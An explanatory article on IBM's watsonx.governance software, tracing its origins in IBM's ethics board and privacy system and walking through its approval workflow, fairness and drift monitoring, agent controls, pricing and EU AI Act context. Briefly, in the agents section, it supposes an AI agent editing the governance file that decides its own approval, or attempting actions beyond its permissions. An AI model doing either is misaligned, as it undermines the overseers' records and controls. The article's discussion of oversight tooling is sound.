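# IBM watsonx.governance and the sale of AI governance software

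## What is watsonx.governance, and how did it grow out of IBM's own practice?

IBM watsonx.governance is software that companies use to keep track of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It combines a register of AI systems, workflows for assessing and approving them, tests for the models inside them, and a library of laws and standards to compare the systems with. IBM has sold it since 5 December 2023, and customers can run it in the cloud or on their own machines. It is a tool for AI governance, which means the rules, roles and records an organisation uses to decide which AI systems it may use and to check how they behave.

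IBM markets the product to large companies and governments. An insurer, for example, might use one model to price policies and another to flag suspicious claims, rent a chatbot from a supplier, and have employees who signed up for a dozen AI services without telling anyone. Before a compliance officer can check whether these systems are lawful, someone has to record what they are, who is responsible for each one and which rules apply to it. This record is called an AI inventory. Its basic entry is the use case, meaning one intended use of AI, because the same language model may be harmless when it summarises meeting notes and heavily regulated when it screens loan applications. On its product page, IBM also advertises the detection of "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without approval. In *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, an announcement on IBM's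 website, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) write that buyers are under pressure to manage risk and show compliance with new rules, and they concede that the market is still taking shape.

Some of those rules are law and others are voluntary, and IBM lists three prominently. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on organisations that build or use AI in the EU market. According to *AI Governance*, a paper that also presents IBM's product, these duties grow with the risk a system poses to safety, security or fundamental rights. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and handling the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to manage its AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

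IBM announced watsonx.governance on 14 November 2023 as one of three products in its watsonx family, alongside watsonx.ai, a studio for building AI models, and watsonx.data, a store for the data they use. In the press release, IBM (2023) likened watsonx.governance to a "nutrition label" for AI, and Kareem Yusuf, a senior vice president at IBM Software, praised its "ability to translate regulations into enforceable policies". ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* described three functions at the time. The software tracked a model throughout its life and alerted people when the model behaved in unintended ways. It measured accuracy, bias and drift, which is a change in a model's input data or accuracy since it was tested. It also automated much of the risk assessment and marked the points where a human has to step in.

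The first release may have governed fewer models than the press release implies. In the press release, IBM promised to govern models from "other model providers" as well as its own, but according to Futurum Group's *IBM watsonx.governance Set for General Availability in December*, IBM planned to wait until the first quarter of 2024 to add governance of models from any vendor.

IBM says watsonx.governance grew out of its own experience. If so, buyers are getting a tool shaped by years of use inside a very large company, rather than a set of older products under a new name. Nearly all public information about that experience comes from IBM's own case studies and articles, most of which end by inviting readers to explore the product.

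### The board, the questionnaire and the privacy system

IBM appointed a global leader for AI ethics in 2015, announced its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018 and formed an AI Ethics Board in 2019, according to its review of the board's first five years (IBM, 2024). The board, whose members come from across the company, decides on the ethics of technology that IBM develops, deploys or uses. IBM still called it the AI Ethics Board in November 2024 but had renamed it the Responsible Technology Board by the time of a 2025 case study, *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*. The board's remit now also covers other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing.

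Shortly before the product went on sale, the board's co-chairs, Christina Montgomery and Francesca Rossi, described the four roles in the company's framework in an article for IBM. A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees the board and helps decide how much risk the company will accept. The board reviews and decides. Each business unit has AI Ethics Focal Points, employees trained in the subject who are the first to review a proposed use of AI. An Advocacy Network of other employees promotes the principles within their teams.

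The focal points do most of the daily work. Reed describes the procedure in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, which summarises a study of IBM by the research firm Gartner. When an ethics concern comes up, the focal point for that business unit opens an assessment. Low-risk cases go no further. For higher-risk ones, the focal point completes a formal risk assessment and sends it to the board. The guidelines cover the intended use and whom it might harm, privacy law and industry regulation, IBM's ethics principles, and the board's earlier decisions. They also list uses that always need the board's approval.

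This is a sensible way for one committee to supervise a company of more than 250,000 people. Outside the listed uses, however, the board sees only what the focal points choose to forward, so the quality of the process depends on employees recognising problems in their own unit's projects. IBM does not report in its five-year review how many use cases the board refused or changed, so it is hard to judge how strict the process is.

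The programme's written guidance is Ethics by Design, a method for building ethical checks into technology development. IBM published an internal playbook for it in 2021. In a case study of its Chief Privacy Office, IBM (2023) says it trains its system owners in the method and requires them to follow it, which includes filling in an "Evidence Questionnaire" about their system. The playbook gives developers metrics, ways of reducing problems and a choice of tools. Many of the tools are IBM's own, including AI Fairness 360 and Watson OpenScale for testing fairness and AI FactSheets 360 for documentation.

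IBM keeps the answers in a system that grew out of privacy law, according to *Building trust in AI*, an IBM case study from March 2024. Until the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), IBM had handled data protection region by region. The regulation forced it to coordinate globally, and it built a company-wide Privacy and AI Management System (PIMS). The Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology (OPRT), apparently the successor to the Chief Privacy Office of the 2023 documents, runs PIMS. By 2024 the system tracked more than 5,500 applications and business processes. It registers each new AI system that IBM puts into production, sends it through a risk assessment and monitors it afterwards. Lee Cox, the IBM vice president responsible for integrated governance, said that process owners no longer have to work out which laws apply to them and see only the tasks that the system generates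 for them.

IBM is inconsistent about the system's age. It wrote in its 2024 case study that the office "upgraded" PIMS in late 2022, but in its 2025 case study that the office "launched" PIMS in 2022. Most likely, a privacy system already existed and IBM began using it in earnest for AI in 2022.

Even then, a team might face separate processes for privacy, ethics review and permission to use a dataset. IBM responded with the Integrated Governance Program (IGP), which puts privacy, AI systems, ethics reviews and data clearance into one set of workflows and includes PIMS as a component. IBM says the IGP has made data clearance faster. In *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program*, an article on IBM's website, Brown credits the IGP to collaboration between the OPRT, the Chief Data Office, the legal regulatory team and the Responsible Technology Board.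 The board also contributed to an "AI Baseline", a list of principles that recur across regulations and voluntary commitments. Such a list should save work when a new law arrives, since the company can look for gaps instead of starting afresh.

### The system of 2023 and what IBM put in the box

The Chief Privacy Office case study is the most detailed public description of how the records fit together. IBM had thousands of internal AI systems, each with a responsible owner, and wanted the same kinds of facts about all of them: the model's purpose, a description of its data, the results of bias tests before release, and its performance and bias in use. The office combined the requirements of several laws, standards and company directives, including New York City's law on hiring algorithms, into a single workflow so that owners would not have to answer the same question several times.

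Four IBM products each did part of the work. The last column of the table comes from IBM's installation documentation, which lists what a customer gets with watsonx.governance.

| Step | IBM product | Use inside IBM in 2023 | Place in watsonx.governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | OpenPages | Identifies AI systems for the inventory and gathers compliance data from the systems and their owners | The features for governing model risk |
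| Consolidate | Knowledge Catalog | Holds the collected facts in one store of metadata | Not on the list |
| Display | AI Factsheets | Produces a record of how a model was trained, its expected results and its use | Included |
| Monitor | Watson OpenScale | Detects bias and drift | Included |

OpenPages is governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which banks and other regulated firms use to record risks, controls, approvals and legal duties of all kinds, including those related to AI. Watson OpenScale does the statistical work. Its bias checks include disparate impact, which analysts usually express as the rate of favourable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group.

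Three of the four products went into watsonx.governance, along with new features for generative AI. The product's entry in IBM's cloud catalogue, IBM's *watsonx.governance*, still has a web address named after OpenScale, and IBM's OpenPages documentation describes watsonx.governance as OpenPages combined with other services. Knowledge Catalog remained separate. In the 2025 case study, IBM lists it beside watsonx.governance among the technologies of the IGP, along with OpenPages and a data platform, Cloud Pak for Data. A customer who wanted to copy IBM's arrangement would therefore need to buy more than one product.

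### FactSheets: from the customer's label to the auditor's file

AI Factsheets began in IBM's research laboratories, and the idea changed considerably before it became part of the product. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed in *FactSheets* that suppliers of AI services write a document about each service for customers to examine. They took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document manufacturers in telecommunications and transport use to give written assurance that a product meets a standard. These declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier does the testing.

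They argued that buyers of AI services know much less about those services than the suppliers do. A developer who rents a transcription service, for example, sends in audio and gets back text, but cannot see the models in between or the data that trained them. Buyers who cannot tell good services from bad ones choose badly, and suppliers who test carefully get no reward for it. A FactSheet would tell the buyer what the service is for, how well it performs, how safe and secure it is, and where its data and models came from. The proposed questions included which datasets the supplier tested on, whether anyone checked those datasets for bias, how the service will perform on data unlike its training data, and when the supplier last updated the models.

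Arnold and colleagues saw that a supplier could pass its own tests by choosing easy ones, so they wanted common test conditions and metric definitions precise enough for a customer to repeat the measurement. Suppliers could add results to a FactSheet but never delete them, and any change to the service would require a new version. They expected adoption to start voluntarily and spread through market pressure, as it had with energy labels on appliances. They thought third-party certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses. A company could still keep the details of its algorithm private for competitive reasons.

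Two years later, some of the same researchers had produced FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, and the experience had moved them away from a common form. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) concluded that "one size does not fit all". In a regulated industry, a FactSheet might run to a hundred pages or more, while a start-up selling a small text-analysis component might need a few lines. The paper sets out seven steps. A team first interviews the people who will read the document, then the people who hold the facts. It drafts a template of questions and tries to fill it in. The people who will produce FactSheets in practice then complete one, and the intended readers say what is missing or confusing. Finally, the team repeats the process for other audiences.

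The intended reader changed as well. Richards and colleagues illustrated the method with a data scientist who builds a model and a validator who assesses it, both inside the development process. Outside review boards, regulators and customers come in mainly at the seventh step, where the paper suggests it may be time to look outward. The worked example is still written for outsiders, in this case developers browsing an open catalogue of models. But the 2018 proposal was meant to let buyers compare suppliers, which they cannot do if each organisation writes its own template. Richards and colleagues expected shared standards to emerge eventually.

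In the commercial version, software collects facts about the models a customer chooses to track, from the first request through development and into use. IBM kept the old phrase "declarations of conformity" in the 2023 case study but named "internal compliance and audit teams" as the readers. A company can also open the files to regulators and outside auditors. Under the original plan, the maker of an AI service would describe it to prospective buyers, whereas a company using watsonx.governance typically documents the AI it uses, largely for its own staff.

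That gives up the competitive pressure on which Arnold and colleagues had relied. If no customer compares the documents, suppliers gain nothing by being more open than their rivals, and companies keeping internal records don't have to run the same tests as each other. But the documents do get written. Arnold and colleagues had worried that filling in a FactSheet is laborious and hoped that software would one day do nearly all of it, and the product does automate much of the work. A company can also require the record for approval, so that a validator needs it before a model goes live. A voluntary label might never have had such a use. Internal records may also be franker than public ones, though IBM has published no evidence of this.

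### Which came first?

Brown reports that IBM acts as "Client Zero" for its own technology, refining tools internally before offering them to customers, and IBM calls the IGP a "living lab". That order does not fit the first release of watsonx.governance well, because the privacy office assembled the main parts of its 2023 system from IBM's own products rather than inventing them for later sale. Neera Mathur, the engineer who leads the technical side of IBM's privacy work, told Brown that in building the IGP her team listened to the client, and "in this case, the client was IBM".

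The dates also suggest that the packaged product reached customers before IBM's central governance system adopted it. In March 2024, three months after watsonx.governance went on sale, IBM wrote in a case study that future versions of PIMS would reflect the product, although the same case study already lists it among PIMS's components. By 2025 the IGP ran on watsonx.governance. IBM's offices had certainly used OpenPages, AI Factsheets and OpenScale together before the launch, however.

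IBM did build some of its internal work on AI ethics into the product. The clearest case is the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's published catalogue of AI risks, which began as a white paper by the ethics board and which the software now uses to suggest risks for a use case. IBM calls this a prime example of the board's work feeding back into its products. In 2024 the board's members included Ritika Gunnar, the general manager in charge of product management for IBM's data and AI software, so there was an obvious link between the board and IBM's products. She also had a commercial interest in the technology whose ethics the board reviewed. IBM sells its organisational experience separately. At the launch, it offered consultants to help clients set up their own ethics boards.

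Mathur also told Brown that her group had begun working with the product teams to improve the software, using what the group had learned from deploying it across IBM. Brown does not name a feature that resulted, but a good candidate is the enterprise governance accelerator, which IBM added to watsonx.governance in December 2025. IBM says the accelerator has a catalogue of approved data, models, agents and applications, a dashboard for executives, and a standard procedure for requesting to reuse an item from the catalogue, with built-in assessments for "responsible technology" and compliance.

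The three functions all have counterparts inside IBM. The IGP connects to a catalogue of models and datasets that the company has cleared in advance for reuse, it handles requests for data clearance and ethics review in one workflow, and PIMS feeds its results to governance dashboards. The label on the assessments also matches the new name of the board. IBM does not mention the IGP when it describes the three functions, so the claim that they grew out of it is an inference from these similarities. The inference is fairly safe, because the people who run the IGP were by then helping the product team plan new features.

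## How does the software take an AI system from proposal to monitoring?

A hypothetical bank wants a model to screen applications for personal loans. The model is an ordinary machine-learning classifier that uses an applicant's income, debts, job history and age to predict whether they will repay. Before anyone builds it, the lending department has to get it through an approval workflow. The IBM manual *Simplify Your AI Journey* (Rangarao, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes the product's default workflow, though customers can change almost any step.

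### From proposal to approval

Someone in the lending department creates a use case in the software's console, giving it a name, a description, an owner and a responsible business unit. The owner or a risk assessor then enters an assumed level of risk and records whether the system will use a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). They also name a technical owner and the stakeholders who will approve or reject the project. A bank can fix the list of stakeholders in advance with a template. Otherwise, the people who want the project may end up choosing who approves it.

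The software next issues two questionnaires. One checks whether the EU AI Act applies and classifies the use case as prohibited, high risk, limited risk, minimal risk or out of scope. It follows fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same category. The Act treats assessing the creditworthiness of individuals as high risk, so accurate answers should give the loan model that rating. According to *AI development & AI governance* (2024), a slide deck from IBM Germany, the software keeps the answers for auditors, and IBM will update the questionnaire when the Act changes. The questionnaire is optional in the default workflow, so a bank that wants it completed for every project has to configure the software to require it.

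The other questionnaire is used to identify risks, and the owner cannot skip it. If the owner answered that the training data contains personal information, for instance, the software would copy the matching entry from the AI Risk Atlas into the use case. A person must then accept or reject each risk before the case can move on. In the typical process that Rangarao and colleagues describe, a subject expert also reviews the list and adds the laws, internal policies and controls relevant to those risks.

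Finally, the software notifies the stakeholders, who in a bank would probably include legal, technology and cybersecurity staff, and records their comments. A single refusal blocks the project. If they all agree, the software marks the use case "Approved for Development" and informs its owners.

Fixed rules make the result predictable and easy to audit, but they use only what the owner enters. Suppose the lending department writes that a loan officer makes every decision, when in practice the officers will accept whatever the model recommends. The software can't detect this and bases the rating on the inaccurate answer, so the expert and the stakeholders have to catch the error.

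### Where the list of risks comes from

IBM's ethics board wrote the white paper behind the AI Risk Atlas because the company's older tools, which measured problems such as unfairness in traditional models, had not kept up with generative AI. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that generative AI brought new risks, including hallucination (false output that looks plausible), faster than researchers could find ways to measure them. The atlas sorts risks by where they originate: in a system's inputs, during inference (when the model runs), in its outputs, or outside the technology. Each entry explains the risk and why it matters, gives a public example where one exists, and points to related entries in other catalogues. IBM has since added a fifth category for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software.

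*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a rival catalogue by AI auditors, ranks the Atlas among the most practically serious published frameworks but finds two weaknesses. The Atlas sorts risks by technical stage, which suits developers, but regulators sort them by kind of harm, so the Atlas is harder to match to the law. The auditors also think IBM puts too much weight on automated detection and too little on human procedures, where they say many real failures begin. An example would be a loan officer who stops reading the files of refused applicants. The auditors have an interest in promoting their own list, although it is also available through IBM's tools.

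Turning a catalogue into a questionnaire also takes a good deal of judgement. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) tried it with five risks from the Atlas. The researchers needed to know which facts about a use indicate each risk, and at which stage of development someone could know them. The Atlas did not contain enough of this information, so they relied on existing benchmarks and a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom was also an author. They concluded that people need to answer questions at several stages. That is a problem for a process in which the owner answers most questions at the start, when the bank may not yet have chosen its training data.

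IBM's researchers have tried to automate more of this with Risk Atlas Nexus, a free, open-source toolkit. It links the Atlas to other risk lists, including those of NIST and MIT, so an organisation using one list can find equivalent entries in another. It also connects risks to tests and remedies. A language model can read a description of a use case, pick out the relevant risks and draft answers to a compliance questionnaire. *GAF-Guard* (2025) gives these functions to AI agents. Bagehorn and colleagues still consider human oversight and manual checking essential for compliance.

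*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) provides the best published evidence on how well a language model does this. The team built a proof of concept at IBM Research and tested it on 42 use cases invented by a language model, comparing its questionnaire answers with ones that people had checked. A small IBM model, Granite 3 8B, answered 40% of multiple-choice questions correctly without examples to follow and 73% with them. With examples, its score also rose from 60% to 81% on yes/no questions and from 73% to 81% on free-text questions.

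Accuracy rose to about 91% on multiple-choice and free-text questions when the system could suggest a few answers and let the user choose. That figure seems to hold only if the user always picks the right one. The yes/no result is more worrying, because one sample question is whether the data includes personal information, and a wrong "no" could leave a serious risk out of the file. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

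Daly and colleagues also had language models extract facts from the documentation of a single AI model. With the best general-purpose instructions, the system found 88% of the facts on a handmade list, and 77% of what it extracted was on the list. A second language model judged whether two facts matched. Under exact matching, which rejected even the same fact written in reverse order, the figures fell to 48% and 17%. The researchers recommend showing people the evidence for each fact so that they can check the doubtful ones. Neither test measured whether the system attaches the right risks to a use case, which matters most for the loan model.

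### From approval to live use

Once the stakeholders approve the loan model, data scientists build it and link it to the use case. The software opens a factsheet for the model and tracks it through three stages, which IBM calls development, validation and operation. Running an evaluation moves the model from development to validation, and promoting it to the bank's production environment moves it to operation.

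The label "Validation" means that someone has tested the model, which may have failed. A person still has to choose the test data and decide whether the results are good enough. For a generative AI prompt, Rangarao and colleagues advise a test set of at least ten records. Ten may be enough to show that a prompt broadly works, but would be far too few to check lending decisions for bias. Monitoring is a separate task, and someone has to choose the measures and switch them on after the model goes live.

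The software can also help the bank explain individual decisions. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a refusal. A third, from IBM Research, calculates how much the inputs would have to change to reverse the decision. For example, it could show a loan officer that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval.

### The fairness check

To monitor the loan model for bias, the bank selects an applicant characteristic, a favourable outcome and the groups to compare. Suppose it compares applicants aged 18 to 25, the monitored group, with everyone older. The software then calculates the disparate impact ratio, described in IBM's product documentation page *Fairness evaluations*. If the model approves 360 of 600 older applicants (60%) and 180 of 400 younger ones (45%), the ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. The software raises an alert if the threshold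 is 0.80, a common but disputed cut-off.

| Case | Older applicants approved | Younger applicants approved | Ratio | Alert at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 360 of 600 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 | Yes |
| 18 more younger applicants approved | 360 of 600 (60%) | 198 of 400 (49.5%) | 0.825 | No |
| 23 fewer older applicants approved | 337 of 600 (56.2%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.80 | No |

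In the last case, the ratio is just above the threshold, so the alert clears even though no younger applicant is better off. The reviewer therefore needs to look at the approval rates as well as the ratio.

The bank sets the threshold and the minimum sample size for the live monitor, and IBM's documentation gives no default for either. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* does give the 80% figure as a default, but AutoAI is a tool for building models. The minimum sample size matters because small groups produce erratic ratios. One extra approval raises the ratio by about 0.004 with 400 younger applicants, but by about 0.04 with 40. According to IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale*, which covers the older product, the software waits until it has enough records before it evaluates.

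The live score may also differ from the simple ratio. IBM's *Calculating fairness* describes an hourly calculation on the most recent records, in which the software copies each application, changes the applicant's group and sends the copy back to the model. It then adds the copies of younger applicants, relabelled as older, to the older group, and vice versa.

Suppose the loan model gives age no weight but approves 60% of older applicants and 45% of younger ones, because younger applicants earn less. Changing an applicant's age then changes no decision. Each enlarged group contains the same 1,000 applications, of which the model approves 540, so the ratio between the groups' approval rates is 1. If the software enlarged only the older group, the ratio would be 45% divided by 54%, or 0.83. In either case, the software would raise no alert about the gap between older and younger applicants.

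Swapping the groups therefore tests whether the model responds to age itself, whereas the simple ratio measures the difference in outcomes. Both are useful, but a compliance officer has to know which one is on the screen. IBM also offers a check for indirect bias when a characteristic is left out of the model's training data. It looks for inputs linked to that characteristic, such as student status, which can indicate youth.

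If the monitor finds bias, the bank has two options, according to IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions*. Passive debiasing runs automatically every hour and reveals the bias, while active debiasing changes the model's behaviour in real time. The bank's lawyers should review active debiasing before anyone turns it on, because adjusting individual loan decisions to correct a difference between groups could be unlawful in some countries.

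### Drift and generated text

A fair and accurate model can get worse when its applicants change. To detect this drift, the software compares live data with a baseline, which can be the training data, the test data or earlier production data. For ordinary inputs such as income, it divides the values into bins and checks whether their distribution has changed. It also trains a second model on the loan model's baseline behavior and uses it to estimate changes in the loan model's quality. For text, it can compare word counts and numerical representations of meaning. The software scores each kind of drift separately.

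If the bank launched a phone app that attracted younger borrowers, the income and age scores would rise. The rise would show that the bank's applicants had changed, but not whether the model's decisions had become worse. A person would have to find out why the scores rose and decide whether to retrain the model. A bank that uses last year's production data as its baseline will also get no warning of problems that already existed last year.

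Generated text needs other measures. Suppose the bank also has an assistant that answers loan officers' questions by looking up passages in its lending policy. An officer asks whether an applicant with a temporary contract can get a loan. Context relevance measures whether the assistant retrieved the right passage. Faithfulness measures how well the answer agrees with that passage, and answer relevance measures whether it addresses the question. An answer can score well on faithfulness and still be wrong if the passage comes from a policy the bank has since replaced.

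Some quality measures compare the output with a reference answer written in advance. Others need no reference, so the bank can apply them to live conversations. The software can also use a language model as the judge, which saves work but adds another model that can make mistakes. The bank sets its own alert limits, such as a minimum faithfulness score. In IBM's developer library, limits default to zero, so a minimum left unchanged would probably never trigger an alert.

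### Agents, and who can stop them

Suppose the bank adds an agent that collects payslips, requests credit reports and passes complete applications to the screening model. The system could then take a wrong action, such as opening the wrong customer's account, as well as make a bad prediction. In June 2025, IBM (2025) announced that it was extending watsonx.governance to such systems. Developers could build evaluation points into an agent to measure faithfulness and relevance while it works, which helps them find the step where something went wrong. IBM planned to add a risk assessment for new agents, audit trails of their actions and a catalogue of their tools later that month.

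By April 2026, the software's workflow for registering AI agents included a standard risk assessment, according to *Securing AI Risk* (Sosa, 2026), a post on IBM's community site. The assessment covers an agent's training data, inputs and output behaviour before release. The same update let AI agents work on the governance records. That could save staff a lot of typing, but a bank would have to make sure an agent could not edit the file used to decide its own approval. Sosa writes that the design preserves traceability and control.

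The inventory is useful only if it contains the agents that people run. Another IBM product, Guardium AI Security, can search cloud systems and code repositories for unregistered AI. If it found an agent that a branch had built on its own, it could start an approval workflow in watsonx.governance. Guardium also tests AI systems for security weaknesses and can check the text going into and out of them against the bank's security policies.

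An approved agent can still misbehave, and IBM relies largely on other products to prevent that. *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) assigns the live controls to watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's software for running agents, and governance, risk and compliance to watsonx.governance. Orchestrate already had real-time monitoring and policy-based controls in October 2025, according to IBM (2025). A year later, *IBM watsonx Orchestrate advances enterprise AI agent management with new capabilities* (Livingston, 2026) announced a gateway that IBM calls a "single enforcement layer" for agents and models from several suppliers. Orchestrate's catalogue of approved agents also uses the AI Risk Atlas.

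HashiCorp Vault, another IBM product, controls access and stores the passwords and keys that software uses to reach other systems. IBM (2026) announced in October that Vault would issue agents short-lived credentials limited to what each one needs, and that the bank could revoke them when an agent tried something it had no permission to do. A linked service, Agent Identity, records each agent's owner and authority.

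The division is not complete, since active debiasing in watsonx.governance also changes live results. But if the loan agent tried to open an account unrelated to its work, watsonx.governance would mainly supply the record of what the bank had approved, while Orchestrate or Vault would have to block the attempt. The bank therefore needs to match the permissions in those systems to the approval and update them whenever the approval changes.

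## How is it sold, and what evidence is there that it works?

The hypothetical bank needs an approval workflow for its loan model and a way to monitor the model afterwards. IBM sells these separately on its own cloud. According to IBM's *watsonx.governance purchasing options*, the Risk & Compliance plans cover finding unregistered AI, registering use cases and assessing risks, while Model Management covers documentation, testing and monitoring.

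### What a customer pays for

IBM calls its prices indicative, and they vary by country. In late 2026 the starting prices were as follows.

| Edition | Starting price | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|
| Model Management | $0.64 per unit of use | Model inventory, documentation, tests and monitoring |
| Risk & Compliance, Basic | $3,500 a month | One module, one concurrent user |
| Risk & Compliance, Advanced | $6,450 a month | One module, one concurrent user |
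| Service on Amazon's cloud (AWS) | $42,000 a year | 5 use cases, 25 concurrent users, 12,000 evaluations |
| Software edition on AWS | $441,600 a year | A "starting configuration" |

Model Management is cheap for occasional tests, but its cost grows with use. IBM counts one evaluation of a model as one unit in its plan documentation, which lists a rate of $0.60 per unit instead of $0.64. If each run of an hourly fairness check counts as an evaluation, checking one model for a year would use 8,760 units and cost about $5,600 at the $0.64 rate.

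With one concurrent user, only one person can be logged in at a time. That would be awkward when lawyers, engineers and security staff all comment on a project, so the bank would probably pay for more users. The Basic plan allows up to 25 concurrent users and the Advanced plan up to 200, but IBM doesn't list the price of adding one.

The AWS service combines both halves of the product. According to AWS Marketplace's *IBM watsonx.governance as a Service*, model evaluations work only in Amazon's Mumbai region, which could rule them out for a European bank that has to keep customer data in the EU. Extra capacity costs $15,960 a unit, but the listing does not define the unit. IBM's price list mentions packs of ten use cases. A bank with 55 use cases would pay $121,800 a year if a unit is one pack, or $840,000 if it is a single use case. The first reading is much more likely, but a buyer should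 get the definition confirmed in writing.

The AWS Marketplace listing for the most expensive edition, *IBM watsonx.governance as a software*, is just as unclear about the unit. IBM says it prices the software by the number of virtual processor cores, so the bill depends on the size of the installation.

The price list leaves out consulting and the Compliance Accelerators, a paid add-on with content on laws and standards. IBM has sold help with setting up ethics boards since the launch. In 2025, it added consulting services that start by finding a client's AI systems and their weaknesses and go on to advise on changing regulations. IBM said its consultants had helped "hundreds of clients worldwide on AI strategy and governance", including the British lender Nationwide Building Society and the telecoms group e&. Some of those clients may never have bought the software. IBM gives no revenue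 figure or customer total for watsonx.governance on its product page or price list.

### How a law becomes a list of tasks

IBM's *Compliance Accelerators* describes the add-on as a data service. The customer subscribes to a feed of regulatory content, imports it into watsonx.governance and receives updates when the rules change. Each law or standard has a compliance plan, which divides it into obligations and specifies the evidence that the owner of a use case needs to provide. The laws and standards listed in Enterprise AI World's *IBM Weaves Together AI Governance and Security with New Integrations* include the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, New York City's law on hiring algorithms, and SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on the models banks use.

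The software helps staff work out which plans apply to a use case, depending on its purpose and region. They then match each requirement to one or more controls, the measures the company takes to meet it. People judge how well the controls work and give each requirement a score, according to IBM's *watsonx.governance Regulatory Compliance Management (RCM) workflows*. The software checks daily whether they have completed every group of requirements in a plan and, when they have, opens an assessment of the whole plan. Managers can see possible gaps across the company on a dashboard, according to IBM's *AI Compliance*, and can reset the scores when a new assessment cycle begins.

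One requirement for the loan model would be human oversight. The bank might adopt a control requiring a loan officer to review every refusal, and the best evidence would be a log of cases where officers overruled the model. But the bank could instead file a written policy telling officers to review refusals. The record might then look complete even if no officer had ever overruled the model, unless the person scoring the control asked for the log.

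Much of this content comes from Credo AI, a company that specialises in AI governance. On 28 April 2025, it announced that IBM would sell Credo AI's Policy Packs under the name Compliance Accelerators. The sale is covered by an OEM agreement, under which one firm sells another's product as part of its own. Singh (2025), Credo AI's chief executive, calls the packs the add-on's "content engine" in *Credo AI and IBM Empowering Trustworthy AI through OEM Collaboration*.

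Credo AI also sells a governance platform that competes with IBM's. Singh writes that only Credo AI's direct customers get all of its features and content, and the company presents the add-on to IBM's customers as an introduction to what else it can do. IBM gets legal content without writing all of it, and Credo AI reaches large companies that already pay for AI governance. The arrangement could become awkward if IBM's customers switched to Credo AI, or if Credo AI kept its best material for itself. Neither company has published the financial terms in its announcements.

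IBM has turned to CUBE, a compliance technology firm, for news of changes in the law. In June 2026, Ashoori and Byrd listed regulatory monitoring among the features IBM planned to add. Three months later, Global Custodian's *CUBE, IBM partner on AI regulatory monitoring* reported that IBM would build CUBE's regulatory information into watsonx.governance. IBS Intelligence reported that some of CUBE's tools would also go into AI Control Tower, a product of IBM's rival ServiceNow. A customer choosing between the two platforms may therefore find some of the same regulatory information in both.

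### How much of the EU AI Act applies?

IBM's main argument for the add-on is growing regulatory pressure, and the first law it names is the EU AI Act. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that matter most to the bank. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortly before the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original dates for high-risk systems come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

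| Duties | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans and staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Apply |
| Transparency, such as labelling AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Apply; some older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the labelling rule |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None (added in 2026) | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
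| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The bank therefore has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for its loan model. It still has to follow privacy and discrimination law in the meantime.

The delay came partly because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. A company that follows the Act's "harmonised" standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management for AI providers. National governments were also late in setting up their supervisory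 arrangements. Until the remaining standards appear, even a careful vendor has to guess at some of the evidence a regulator will accept.

The postponement weakens the case for buying in a hurry, but companies still need an inventory of their AI tools. The bans already apply, and one listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* covers emotion recognition in the workplace. A bank that doesn't know which AI tools its branches use can't rule out that one of them infers employees' moods during video calls. Regulators have been able to enforce the bans and the transparency rules since August 2026.

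The changes also give customers a reason to pay for updates. A checklist written at the start of 2026 would now have the wrong date for the loan model and leave out the newest ban. It would also overstate the duty to train staff. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to support its development. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they need not guarantee any particular level. A small company with few AI systems could follow these changes for free on the Commission's website. The feed is more useful to a company with hundreds of systems in many countries, because someone there would have to trace each change to the use cases it affects.

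### Rivals and rankings

Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 17 June 2026. The chart places 13 vendors by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. According to OneTrust, which is itself a Visionary on the chart, the Leaders are IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo, with IBM above the other two. The other Visionaries are ModelOp, Airia, Monitaur and Credo AI, an IBM supplier that Gartner ranks as a competitor. Holistic AI is a Challenger, and SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot are Niche Players.

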